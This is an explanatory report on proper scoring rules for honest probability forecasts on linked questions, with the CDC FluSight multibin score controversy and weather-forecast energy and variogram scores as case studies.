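# Eliciting honest marginal probabilities from AI forecasters on linked questions

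## Marginals, joint forecasts and proper scores

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number between 0 and 1. Weather services, epidemiologists and, increasingly, language models issue such forecasts. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule gives each forecast a number that measures how good it was, and organisers use these numbers to rank forecasters. A forecaster who knows the rule beforehand can choose its forecasts to improve its score, which raises the question of whether it scores best by reporting what it believes. Statisticians answered this question for single events in the 1950s. But an AI forecaster may answer hundreds of questions at once, and many of them will be linked, which means that the answer to one changes the probability of another. For example, the result of an election changes the probability of the policies that could follow. It is then less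 clear whether a score for the whole set still makes the true probability the best answer to every question, or whether a forecaster can get a good total score while giving false answers to some questions.

The marginal probability of an event, or its marginal, is its probability averaged over everything else that might happen. A joint forecast gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to a set of questions. You can calculate the marginal for a yes answer to one question from the joint forecast by adding the probabilities of all the combinations that include that answer. You can't recover the joint forecast from the marginals alone, because they leave out the dependence, which is how the answers to different questions are related.

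### An election and ten policies

Suppose candidates A and B are running for office and a forecaster gives each a 0.5 probability of winning. There are also ten questions, each about whether a different policy will become law. Each policy has probability 0.9 of becoming law if A wins and 0.1 if B wins, and the policies are independent given the winner. The marginal probability of each policy is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

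All eleven marginals are 0.5, as they would be for eleven tosses of a fair coin. But the joint forecast, which covers 2,048 combinations of answers, is very different from that of the coin tosses. In it, two policies have the same outcome with probability 0.82, while two coins would match half the time.

A "true" marginal here means the probability the forecaster believes. A scoring rule can remove the forecaster's reason to report anything else, but it cannot make an ignorant forecaster well informed.

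### Scoring one question

The most obvious scoring rule, under which a forecaster loses one minus the probability it gave to what happened, does not reward honest forecasts. A forecast of 0.8 loses 0.2 if the event occurs and 0.8 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page on a large forecasting website, applies this rule (counted as a reward) to the question of whether a fair die will show a six. A forecaster who reports the true probability of 1/6 expects to lose 0.28, while one who reports 5% expects to lose 0.20 and one who reports 0% expects to lose 0.17.

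A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if any other statement gives a worse one. Some authors treat scores as rewards, but this report treats them as losses, so lower is better. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", writing for meteorologists in 1950. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956.

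Brier's rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Let p be the forecaster's belief and q its report. The proof that the rule is strictly proper takes two lines:

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not contain q, so no report can change it. The squared term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

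The other common rule is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in nats. It is also strictly proper. The expected extra loss from reporting q instead of p is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Metaculus calculates that going from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite log loss, whereas the Brier loss on a yes/no question never exceeds 1.

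### Adding the scores

Now take n questions, linked in any way at all. The forecaster reports q₁, …, qₙ, the answers turn out to be Y₁, …, Yₙ, and the organiser adds up a proper score S for each question. The forecaster's expected total is

E[S(q₁, Y₁) + … + S(qₙ, Yₙ)] = E[S(q₁, Y₁)] + … + E[S(qₙ, Yₙ)].

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations whether or not the terms are independent. Each term on the right depends only on one report and one marginal, so the forecaster minimises the total by minimising each term separately. Since S is proper, reporting the true marginal minimises each term, and if S is strictly proper, no other report does. For the Brier score, false reports raise the expected total score by (q₁ − p₁)² + … + (qₙ − pₙ)², which does not depend on how strongly the questions are linked.

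In the election example, an honest forecaster states 0.5 on all eleven questions and loses 0.25 on each, for a total of 2.75 whatever happens. If it instead shades its ten policy forecasts up to 0.6, its total loss averages 2.05 if A wins and 3.65 if B wins. The average of the two is 2.85, which is 0.10 worse than honesty, and the difference would be the same if the policies were ten independent coin flips. Dependence does increase the spread. The standard deviation of the shaded total is 0.82, compared with 0.32 for coin flips. A forecaster who cares only about the expected total has no use for the extra spread, but other forecasters may.

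### Weights

An organiser can make some questions count for more than others by weighting their scores. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) states a general proposition that a sum of proper scores with nonnegative weights is proper. Each question's expected penalty is multiplied by its weight, so a truthful report still minimises it. However, a forecaster has little incentive to be honest on a question with a small weight, and none on a question with weight zero.

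It still makes sense to give linked questions less weight, because eleven questions that depend on one election provide much less independent evidence about a forecaster's skill than eleven unrelated questions. Metaculus typically changes a question's weight in a tournament when it finds that the question is highly correlated with others. Giving each of the ten policy questions a weight of 0.1 would make them count as one question in total, and 0.5 would still be the best report for each.

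The weights must not depend on how things turn out, however. If the weight w is itself uncertain, the best report on a question with answer Y is E[wY]/E[w], which is the probability of a yes after each possible future has been reweighted by w. For one policy in the election example this gives:

| Weight on the policy question | Best report |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0.50 |
| Doubled if the policy becomes law | 0.67 |
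| Doubled if A wins | 0.63 |
| Counts only if A wins | 0.90 |

Doubling the weight when A wins distorts the report only because the questions are linked. If the policy were independent of the election, the best report on it would stay at 0.5. An organiser who considers each question separately could easily miss this, for instance when deciding after the election which policy questions to keep in the ranking. A policy question that counts only if A wins elicits the probability of the policy given that A wins. That probability is fine to ask for, as long as nobody reads it as a marginal.

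Outcome-dependent weights can also arise less visibly, from how scores are averaged over time. A question such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the end. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the question's whole planned life and enters zeros after an early resolution. If it averaged only over the days until resolution, each day before an early yes would count more than the same day on a question that ran to the end, and forecasters would gain by starting near 100% and coming down later.

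Skill scores have a related fault. They divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the possible improvement, and that divisor depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They cite a 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that the gain from false reports becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. That result is of little help with linked questions, because a long list of them may contain few independent forecasts.

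### Composite scores and the general form

The sum of single-question scores is the simplest of what Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call composite scores. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014) explain how to construct them in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*. A joint forecast implies a forecast for each part of the outcome, such as one question, a pair of questions, or one question given the answer to another. A proper score for a part is therefore also a proper score for the joint forecast. The sum of such scores over any chosen set of parts is proper too, again because expectations add.

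Dawid and Musio give a condition for the total to be strictly proper for the joint forecast: every component must be strictly proper, and the forecasts for the parts must together determine the joint distribution. Eleven marginals of 0.5 do not determine it, since eleven independent fair coins have the same marginals. Scoring all 55 pairs of questions determines more of it. For a pair of policies, the forecaster believes that both pass with probability 0.41, that both fail with probability 0.41, and that each of the two mixed results has probability 0.09. Someone who treats the policies as independent fair coins gives each of the four results a probability of 0.25. Under the four-outcome Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all four, that mistake raises the expected penalty by 0.10 per pair. Scoring the questions in sequence, each one given all the earlier answers, determines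 the joint distribution completely, and with log scores the total is the log score of the joint forecast.

If the forecaster hands over only the list of marginals, theory gives a complete description of the proper scores available. Choose a convex function G of the list, that is, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. Draw the tangent plane to G at the reported list q, and let the loss be minus the height of that plane at the actual list of answers y:

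L(q, y) = −G(q) − G′(q)·(y − q)

Because the plane is flat, its average height over the possible answers is its height at the average answer, which is the list p of true marginals. A convex function never dips below its tangent planes, so the expected loss is at least −G(p), and the honest report q = p attains this value. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) contains a short proof along these lines, with rewards in place of losses. *A Characterization of Scoring Rules for Linear Properties* (Abernethy and Frongillo, 2012) shows the converse, that any proper score for a quantity of this kind comes from some convex function.

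Taking G to be the sum of all the qᵢ² − qᵢ gives the summed Brier score. Other choices of G combine the questions. For example, an organiser could add the squared difference between the sum of the eleven reports and the number of yes answers. The expected value of this term is the squared error in the sum of the reported marginals plus the variance of the number of yes answers. That variance is 21.15 in the election example but would be 2.75 for eleven independent fair coins, so dependence between the questions can greatly affect the expected loss. The reports don't affect the variance, so reporting the true marginals still minimises the expected loss.

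### What the result assumes

The additivity proof assumes that the forecaster minimises its expected total score. A forecaster that wants to finish first, or whose prize is a nonlinear function of the total, has a different objective. Metaculus, for instance, divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed score, and describes the scheme as "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters given enough independent questions. The additivity proof does not require the questions to be independent.

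It also assumes that the forecaster can report any probabilities it likes. Small restrictions cause small distortions, as when Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1% and a forecaster who believes 0.01% has to overstate it. Restrictions that tie answers together do more damage. If a forecaster must give the same number for two events with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, it gets the best summed Brier score by reporting 0.4, which is wrong for both. Weighting the two scores unequally would move the best report towards the probability of the event with more weight. A language model in training can face a similar problem, because its answers share parameters and improving one may make another worse.

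Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score matters when no forecaster can report the true probability. Suppose an event has probability 0.05, and one forecaster says 0.0001 while another says 0.15. The expected Brier score is better for 0.0001, because it is closer to 0.05, but the expected log score is much better for 0.15.

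The third assumption is that the forecaster cannot influence the outcomes. Even an honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even chance and zero for a certainty. A forecaster that can influence events could therefore lower its expected loss by making them more predictable. The organiser would then have created a bad incentive even if the forecaster reported its marginals honestly. This concern applies to election forecasts that many voters read and to AI systems that act as well as predict.

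### What the sum leaves out

A sum of single-question scores does not measure dependence between the questions. Pic and colleagues point out that, for forecasts of any kind, two joint forecasts with the same marginals get the same scores on single variables. The forecaster who understands that the policies depend on the election and the one who treats all eleven questions as independent coin flips both score 2.75. Yet the first gives a probability of 0.17 to all ten policies becoming law and the second gives 0.001, a difference that would matter to anyone drawing up a budget.

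Dawid and Musio measure the missing dependence by how much the lowest expected loss on one question falls once the answer to another is known. Here, the expected Brier loss on a policy falls from 0.25 to 0.09 when the winner is announced, so the dependence is 0.16. With the log score, it is 0.37 nats.

An organiser who needs this information can often get it by asking more questions. Whether policies 1 and 2 will both pass is itself a yes/no question with a marginal (0.41), and adding it to the list does not affect the additivity proof. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if, under some score, only the true value optimises the expected result. Every marginal is elicitable. Variance is not elicitable by itself, though a score can elicit it together with the mean, so some measures of dependence cannot be elicited by a separate question with its own score.

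Extra questions of this kind overlap logically, so the stated probabilities can contradict one another. Stated probabilities are coherent if a single joint distribution could produce them. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to a win for A and 0.6 to "A wins and policy 1 passes" is incoherent. A bettor could buy a ticket on the win at 0.5, sell one on the combination at 0.6, and be sure of a profit of at least 0.1, because whenever the combination pays out, the win does too. A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and it is possible only against incoherent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found substantial incoherence in language models by computing such profits.

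According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent list of probabilities there is a coherent one with a smaller summed Brier loss in every possible outcome, and that no coherent list can be beaten in this way. The plain sum therefore already penalises incoherence. But coherence is a much weaker requirement than honesty. In the original election example, any eleven numbers between 0 and 1 are coherent, because they could be the probabilities of heads for eleven independent biased coins.

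### How honesty can still fail

Elicitation fails most directly when the scoring rule is improper. The die example used one such rule, and applying weights that depend on outcomes to proper scores produces others.

A rule can also be proper without taking the marginals into account. The variogram score, which meteorologists use to check dependence, compares the forecast differences between pairs of values with the observed differences. Pic and colleagues note that it cannot detect an equal bias in every value. Similarly, in the election example, a joint forecast that raises A's chances from 0.5 to 0.9 but keeps the policy probabilities under each winner the same states a false marginal on all eleven questions. It still gets exactly the same variogram score as the honest forecast.

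Strictly proper joint scores do not have this defect, since only the true joint forecast optimises them. But they combine marginals and dependence in one number, so an imperfect forecaster can make up for false marginals by describing the dependence well.

When a prize depends on rank, variance in the total score helps a forecaster, which it doesn't do when the aim is to minimise the expected total. On linked questions, the forecaster can add a lot of variance with a single bold bet on the election winner. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises the same concern about benchmarks that select the best-scoring model.

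An organiser who cannot wait for outcomes may reward a forecaster for answers that agree with one another. Agreement is easy to check and useful for finding mistakes, but a forecaster can also achieve it with marginals they don't believe. For example, they could report 0.9 for A and 0.82 for every policy, then calculate the probabilities of all the combinations to match.

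## The US influenza forecasting challenge: a score that rewarded false probabilities

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting contest called FluSight every season since 2013/14, except 2020/21. Teams from universities, companies and government agencies submit forecasts each week, and the CDC scores them once it has the final data. Until the 2018/19 season, it used a score that was not proper. A statistician later calculated how much one of the best teams would have gained by reporting false probabilities.

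### Seven linked targets

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the forecasts were about the percentage of doctor visits in which the patient had flu-like symptoms. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) lists seven targets: the week the season starts, the week it peaks, the height of the peak, and the percentage in each of the next four weeks. Teams forecast all seven for the whole country and for each of ten regions, making 77 forecasts a week.

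Some links between these targets are purely logical. The peak is the highest weekly value, so a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.3 to next week's figure being above 5% must give at least 0.3 to the peak being above 5%. The national figure is a weighted sum of the regional ones. *Improving probabilistic infectious disease forecasting through coherence* explains that making regional and national forecasts consistent requires a joint distribution that gives zero probability to any combination in which the national figure differs from that sum. FluSight teams submitted a separate distribution for each target and region.

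Each distribution was a list of probabilities for bins, which were one week wide for the timing targets and 0.1 percentage points wide for the others. Each bin amounts to a yes/no question, such as whether the peak will fall in week 4, so its probability is a marginal. The organisers averaged scores over weeks, targets and locations, under the rules in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*. Honest marginals would therefore have been the best reports if each target's score had been proper, even though the questions were linked.

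### Credit for near misses

FluSight's multibin log score counted the probability in the bin that came true and in the d bins on either side of it. If the outcome falls in bin y, the loss is

−ln(p_{y−d} + … + p_{y+d}).

*Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) reports that d was 1 for every target in the 2015/16 season. The organisers later used d = 5 for the percentage targets, so 11 bins counted, and kept d = 1 for the timing targets.

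They had practical reasons for scoring with a tolerance. A health official has little use for the difference between 2.3% and 2.4% of visits. The CDC also often revises the percentages after first publishing them, which can move the outcome into a neighbouring bin, and a score with a tolerance is less sensitive to such revisions.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If it reports these probabilities and the peak comes in week 4, all three bins count and the loss is zero. If the peak comes in week 3 or week 5, one of the bins falls outside the window and the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. The expected loss is therefore 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.21 nats. If the forecaster instead assigns probability 1 to week 4, its loss is zero whichever of the three weeks the peak comes in. The false report never scores worse than the honest one,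 and it scores better 60% of the time. Under the ordinary log score, the honest report has an expected loss of 1.09 nats and the false one has an infinite expected loss.

Whether the peak will come within a week of week 4 is a yes/no question with its own marginal, and an organiser can score it properly. Under the multibin score, however, the outcome determines which window counts, and that window always contains the outcome. This resembles the outcome-dependent weights of the previous section.

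### Finding the best false report

Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, shows how to calculate the report with the lowest expected loss. Start by replacing each bin's probability with the average over its window of 2d + 1 bins, which gives a blurred copy of the forecast. The sum over a window is 2d + 1 times the average, so

multibin loss of the forecast = log loss of the blurred copy − ln(2d + 1).

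The last term is a constant. Since the log score is proper, the forecaster scores best when the blurred copy is as close as possible to its true belief, so it does better to report something sharper than that belief.

Bracher works through several examples for the peak week, with d = 1:

| Belief for weeks 2 to 6 | Best report for weeks 2 to 6 | Expected loss if honest | Expected loss of best report |
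|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0 | 0.447 | 0.375 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | 0.637 | 0.462 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025 | 0, 0.91, 0, 0.09, 0 | 0.417 | 0.256 |

The forecaster in the second row believes week 4 is the most likely peak but reports a probability of 0 for it. The forecaster in the third row believes there is a 60% chance of a peak in week 2 but reports 0 for that week and 0.91 for week 3.

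The wider window for the percentages produces stranger reports. A forecaster whose belief is spread evenly over 22 bins does best by putting half of its probability on the sixth bin and half on the seventeenth, because every possible outcome is within five bins of one of the two. This lowers the expected loss from 0.85 for the honest report to 0.69. It also makes 20 of the 22 stated marginals zero, although the forecaster believes each is about 0.045.

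### What a real team could have gained

Bracher then applied the method to the national forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016/17. The team's model had performed very well for several years. Bracher treated each submitted distribution as the team's true belief, computed the report with the lowest expected multibin loss, and scored both versions against what happened. The altered forecasts used no extra information about the flu season, and they did better on all seven targets:

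| Target | Average loss, as submitted | Average loss, re-optimised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3 weeks ahead | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 4 weeks ahead | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Onset week | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Peak week | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Peak height | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The average gain over the seven targets is about 0.06 nats. In 2017/18, a model that Reich and colleagues built by combining 21 others, weighted by past performance, beat the CDC's simple average of all submissions by about 0.05 nats on the same kind of score. The comparison is rough because that result comes from a different season and includes the regions, but it suggests that false reporting could have changed the rankings.

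The re-optimised forecasts also looked very different. Onset forecasts that had a single peak now had several, and in one case the most likely week shifted by one week. The one-week-ahead forecasts became a row of spikes with gaps between them, which Bracher thought unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

This evidence comes from one team in one season, and the seven improvements are not fully independent because all seven targets come from the same epidemic curve. The incentive to report false probabilities follows from the scoring formula, so it doesn't depend on these data.

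### The organisers' case

Bracher first published the criticism as a letter in the journal *PNAS*. A group led by Nicholas Reich replied in the same journal, discussing how useful different scoring rules are for public health. The group had already mentioned in print that the score was improper, so they and Bracher disagreed about how much this mattered.

The case for the multibin score is that people can understand it. Reich and colleagues, who include CDC staff, convert the average loss back into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the average probability that a model gave to the values the CDC considered accurate. Their combined model scored 0.337 in 2017/18, which an official can take to mean that it gave, on average, roughly a one-in-three chance to values close enough to the truth. An ordinary log score over bins of 0.1 percentage points has no such convenient meaning.

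But this reading only works if the forecasts are honest. The Los Alamos losses of 0.30 and 0.19 for one week ahead convert to average probabilities of 0.74 and 0.83. The second figure comes from the same forecast as the first, rearranged to suit the score, but an official would think it was a better forecast. Bracher suggested evaluating forecasts with a proper score and publishing more readable measures alongside it, which would keep most of what the organisers wanted.

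Bracher strongly doubted that teams had gamed the score on purpose, and Reich and colleagues largely agreed. They accepted that the score could encourage teams to modify their forecasts, but stated that the forecasts in the FluSight Network, their consortium of four teams, "were not modified in such a way". They added that most of the Network's individual models had been tuned to the proper log score. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, likewise used the proper score to choose the weights in their combined model and for most of their internal testing. These statements cover only some of the entrants, since 22 teams took part in 2017/18.

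Bracher was more worried that teams might game the score by accident. Forecasters routinely tune their models to do well on past data under the contest's own score, which can distort their probabilities. Training an AI forecaster on the multibin score could do the same. Reich and colleagues acknowledged that the Network tuned the weights of its combined models to the multibin score. But over the seven seasons used for tuning, the distributions of the model they chose tended to be slightly too wide, whereas the multibin score favors narrower ones. A weighted average of honest models also has a limited ability to produce spikes. Reich and colleagues nevertheless conceded that a single-bin score would ensure that everyone tuned their forecasts to the same goal.

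### The scores that replaced it

FluSight dropped the tolerance window in 2019/20, the first season after Bracher's letter. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes the new rule as the log score on the single correct bin, with the loss capped at 10 nats so that one forecast of zero can't ruin a team's average. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, which Bracher and Reich later co-wrote, points out that the cap makes even this score improper. A forecaster loses nothing by reporting zero for a bin it believes has a probability below e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, and it can move that probability to other bins. But there were only 131 bins for the percentages, so the most a forecaster could gain is about 0.006 nats, a tenth of what Bracher found for the multibin score.

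A proper score can also reward near misses. One way is to ask, for each week, whether the peak will have come by then, and to add up the Brier scores. A forecast gets one of these questions wrong for each week it is off. In the example with beliefs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for reporting certainty about week 4.

The weighted interval score, which FluSight adopted in 2021/22, approximates a sum of this kind for numerical outcomes. By then COVID-19, which causes similar symptoms, had made the data on doctors' visits hard to interpret, and the CDC had switched to forecasts of hospital admissions for flu. Teams now state a median and a set of intervals. An interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α has a loss of

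(upper end − lower end) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

For a 50% interval, 2/α is 4. Raising the upper end by one admission adds 1 to the loss for the extra width and subtracts 4 if the outcome lies above the interval, so it lowers the expected loss when the outcome has more than a 25% chance of lying above it. The forecaster therefore minimizes expected loss by honestly reporting the value they believe the outcome has a 25% chance of exceeding. The weighted interval score is a weighted average of such losses and the absolute error of the median.

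The CDC's method of ranking models may have a smaller problem. It uses a relative score, which *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* defines as the geometric mean of a model's scores divided by that of a simple baseline model. If the geometric mean is taken over individual forecasts, it can reward forecasts that overstate the forecaster's confidence, even though the underlying score is proper. Suppose an honest forecast would lose 0.20 under either of two equally likely outcomes, while a forecast that bets on the first outcome would lose 0.03 if it happens and 0.57 if it doesn't. The honest forecast has the better ordinary average, 0.20 against 0.30, but the bet has the better geometric mean, 0.13 against 0.20.

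A proper score also doesn't make forecasters well calibrated. In 2023/24 only nine of the 28 models in the CDC's analysis had 95% intervals that contained the outcome more than 90% of the time. Coverage was lowest around the peak in late December. Because the forecasts are linked, one unexpected turn in the epidemic can make many intervals miss at once, so a single season is weak evidence about whether a team is habitually overconfident.

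Results under the new score have been mixed. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021/22. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons up to 2024/25 and found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning models before the pandemic, but they have not done so consistently since. The CDC's combination of the teams' forecasts was among the top performers every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. These teams may have learned from experience, but the same pattern would appear if weaker teams dropped out.

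### Whole trajectories

A trajectory is a possible path of the epidemic over several weeks, and a set of trajectories with probabilities is a joint forecast. The CDC's 2023/24 evaluation uses the weighted interval score and interval coverage, which apply to one week at a time, and has no score for whole trajectories. Hines and colleagues also used the weighted interval score for all four hospital seasons in their review.

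Hospitals need to know how the weeks are linked. Suppose that in each of the next four weeks there is a 0.2 probability that flu admissions will exceed a hospital's capacity. The probability that this happens at least once is 0.2 if it happens either in all four weeks or in none, 0.59 if the weeks are independent, and 0.8 if it can happen in at most one week. Forecasts based on these three assumptions get the same weekly scores, because they all give a probability of 0.2 for each week.

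## Weather forecasting: joint scores that can miss wrong marginals

Weather forecasters often predict many linked quantities at once, such as the wind speed at several places in each of the next 48 hours. They have developed scores for the whole set of predictions, a kind of score FluSight lacked. The two best known for weather forecasts are the energy score and the variogram score. Both are proper, but a forecaster can get the best possible variogram score with marginals that are badly wrong.

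As with hospital capacity, some decisions depend on how the quantities vary together. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes the manager of a network of solar plants who must decide a day ahead which plants to close for maintenance and how much electricity to promise for each hour. The manager pays a heavy fine for any shortfall. A forecast with perfect marginals that treats the plants as independent could lead the manager to keep only the plants in one region running, where a single bank of clouds can shade them all.

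Meteorologists usually express a joint forecast as an ensemble. They run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run gives one possible value for every place and hour. These runs are a sample from the joint forecast, with no formula for the probability of a given outcome, so meteorologists can't calculate the log score directly. They can calculate the energy and variogram scores from the sample alone.

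### The energy score

Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score as a generalisation of an older score for single quantities. Its usual form is

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

F is the joint forecast and y is the list of observed values. X and X′ are independent random draws, or scenarios, from F, ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and E is the average over the draws. The first term is the average distance between the forecast's scenarios and what happened. If this were the whole score, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on one central scenario. The second term removes that incentive by subtracting half the average distance between two scenarios. The score is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite average distance.

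For a single quantity, the energy score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for the questions "will the value be at most z?" over all thresholds z. For a single yes/no question, it is the Brier score. If the forecaster reports q and the answer is yes, the first term is 1 − q and the second is q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − q)².

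### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed an alternative because the energy score had a limited ability to detect wrong correlations. Their score compares the quantities two at a time:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)².

The sum includes each pair of quantities i and j once. Here yᵢ is the observed value of quantity i, and Xᵢ is its value in a random draw from the forecast. The weight wᵢⱼ is usually 1 for every pair, and the power p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. A larger p gives more influence to pairs whose values are far apart.

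For each pair of values, the score takes the size of their difference, raised to the power p, and squares the error in the forecast average of that quantity. The true average minimises the expected squared error, so the true joint forecast minimises every term, and the score is proper. But any other forecast with the same averages does equally well, so the score isn't strictly proper. It therefore misses a bias that is equal in every value. For example, adding 4 metres per second to the forecast wind at every site leaves the differences between sites, and so the score, unchanged.

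Scheuerer and Hamill found in simulations that their score distinguished right from wrong correlations much better than the energy score did, and a case study of five wind parks in Colorado supported this. The forecasts in that study had already been through statistical postprocessing, which normally removes constant errors. The variogram score's failure to detect shared errors is therefore less of a problem for a meteorologist who has corrected the marginals first than for an organiser who uses the score to reward forecasters and has no such correction to rely on.

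### A forecast and its mirror image

With yes/no questions, the difference between two answers is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and raising it to a power doesn't change it. For two questions, the variogram score is therefore the Brier score on a third question, whether the two answers will differ.

Suppose a forecaster believes that both answers will be yes with probability 0.75, only the first with 0.15, only the second with 0.05, and neither with 0.05. The marginals are 0.90 and 0.80, and the answers differ with probability 0.20. Swapping yes and no throughout gives a second forecast with marginals of 0.10 and 0.20, but the answers still differ with probability 0.20. Both forecasts lose 0.04 if the answers match and 0.64 if they differ.

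The table gives expected losses under the forecaster's true beliefs. The last row shows a forecast with the right marginals that treats the questions as independent.

| Joint forecast (both, first only, second only, neither) | Marginals | Summed Brier | Variogram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.75, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.160 | 0.224 |
| Mirror image: 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.75 | 0.10, 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.160 | 0.931 |
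| Independent: 0.72, 0.18, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.164 | 0.225 |

The variogram score rates the mirror image better than the independent forecast, even though the mirror image is wrong about both questions and the independent forecast is right about both. The energy score rates the mirror image far worse than the independent forecast, but it gives the honest and independent forecasts nearly the same score.

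Like the mirror image, a false forecast of 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 gets the same variogram score as the honest one for every outcome. Its marginals are both 0.50. Even with hundreds of linked questions, a forecaster could reverse every marginal without changing its score, because swapping yes and no on all of them leaves every pair's probability of matching unchanged.

### Is the energy score too weak on dependence?

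The energy score's poor reputation comes largely from a technical report, Pinson and Tastu's *Discrimination ability of the Energy score* (2013). They took two normally distributed variables and measured how much the expected score rose when a forecaster got the mean, the variance or the correlation wrong. Errors in the correlation had little effect. If the two variables always move together and the forecaster treats them as independent, the expected score is only 7.4% worse. This penalty grows with the number of variables but stays below 15% for up to 300 of them. If the true correlation between two variables is 0.8, ignoring it worsens the score by less than 4%, and stating 0.4 worsens it by less than 2%. Pinson and Tastu concluded that forecasters had little motivation to work on the dependence between variables.

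Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated the experiment and got the same percentages. When the true correlation was −0.8, a forecast of 0.3 scored 5% worse than the true forecast on the energy score and about 25% worse on the variogram score. But they argued that percentages are the wrong measure. Adding 10 to every energy score, for example, would change no ranking but would make all the percentages tiny. A difference between two forecasts' scores matters if it stands out from its random variation. They measured this with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference by its standard error.

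In the two-question example, treating the questions as independent raises the expected variogram score by 2.3% and the energy score by only 0.5%. But the variogram score's difference also varies more between pairs of questions, so for both scores the average difference is 0.075 times its standard deviation. Under either score, an organiser would need about 1,100 independent pairs of questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. With the log score of the joint forecast, the organiser would need about 550.

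The two scores also performed much more similarly in Ziel and Berk's simulations than the percentages suggest. In the first simulation, they scored 512 forecasts, each made up of 16,384 random draws. When the true correlation was zero, the energy score's test statistic reached about 4 or more, which is strong evidence, for forecast correlations of −0.5 or below and 0.4 or above. The variogram score's test statistic reached that level at −0.5 or below and 0.6 or above.

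In the second simulation, they compared types of error more fairly by building six wrong forecasts that were equally bad according to the log score, two each for the mean, variance and correlation. The true correlation was 0.71. Over 256 forecasts, the energy score's average test statistic was between about 3 and 8 for all six. The variogram score detected the errors in variance and correlation well but could not detect the bias shared by both variables.

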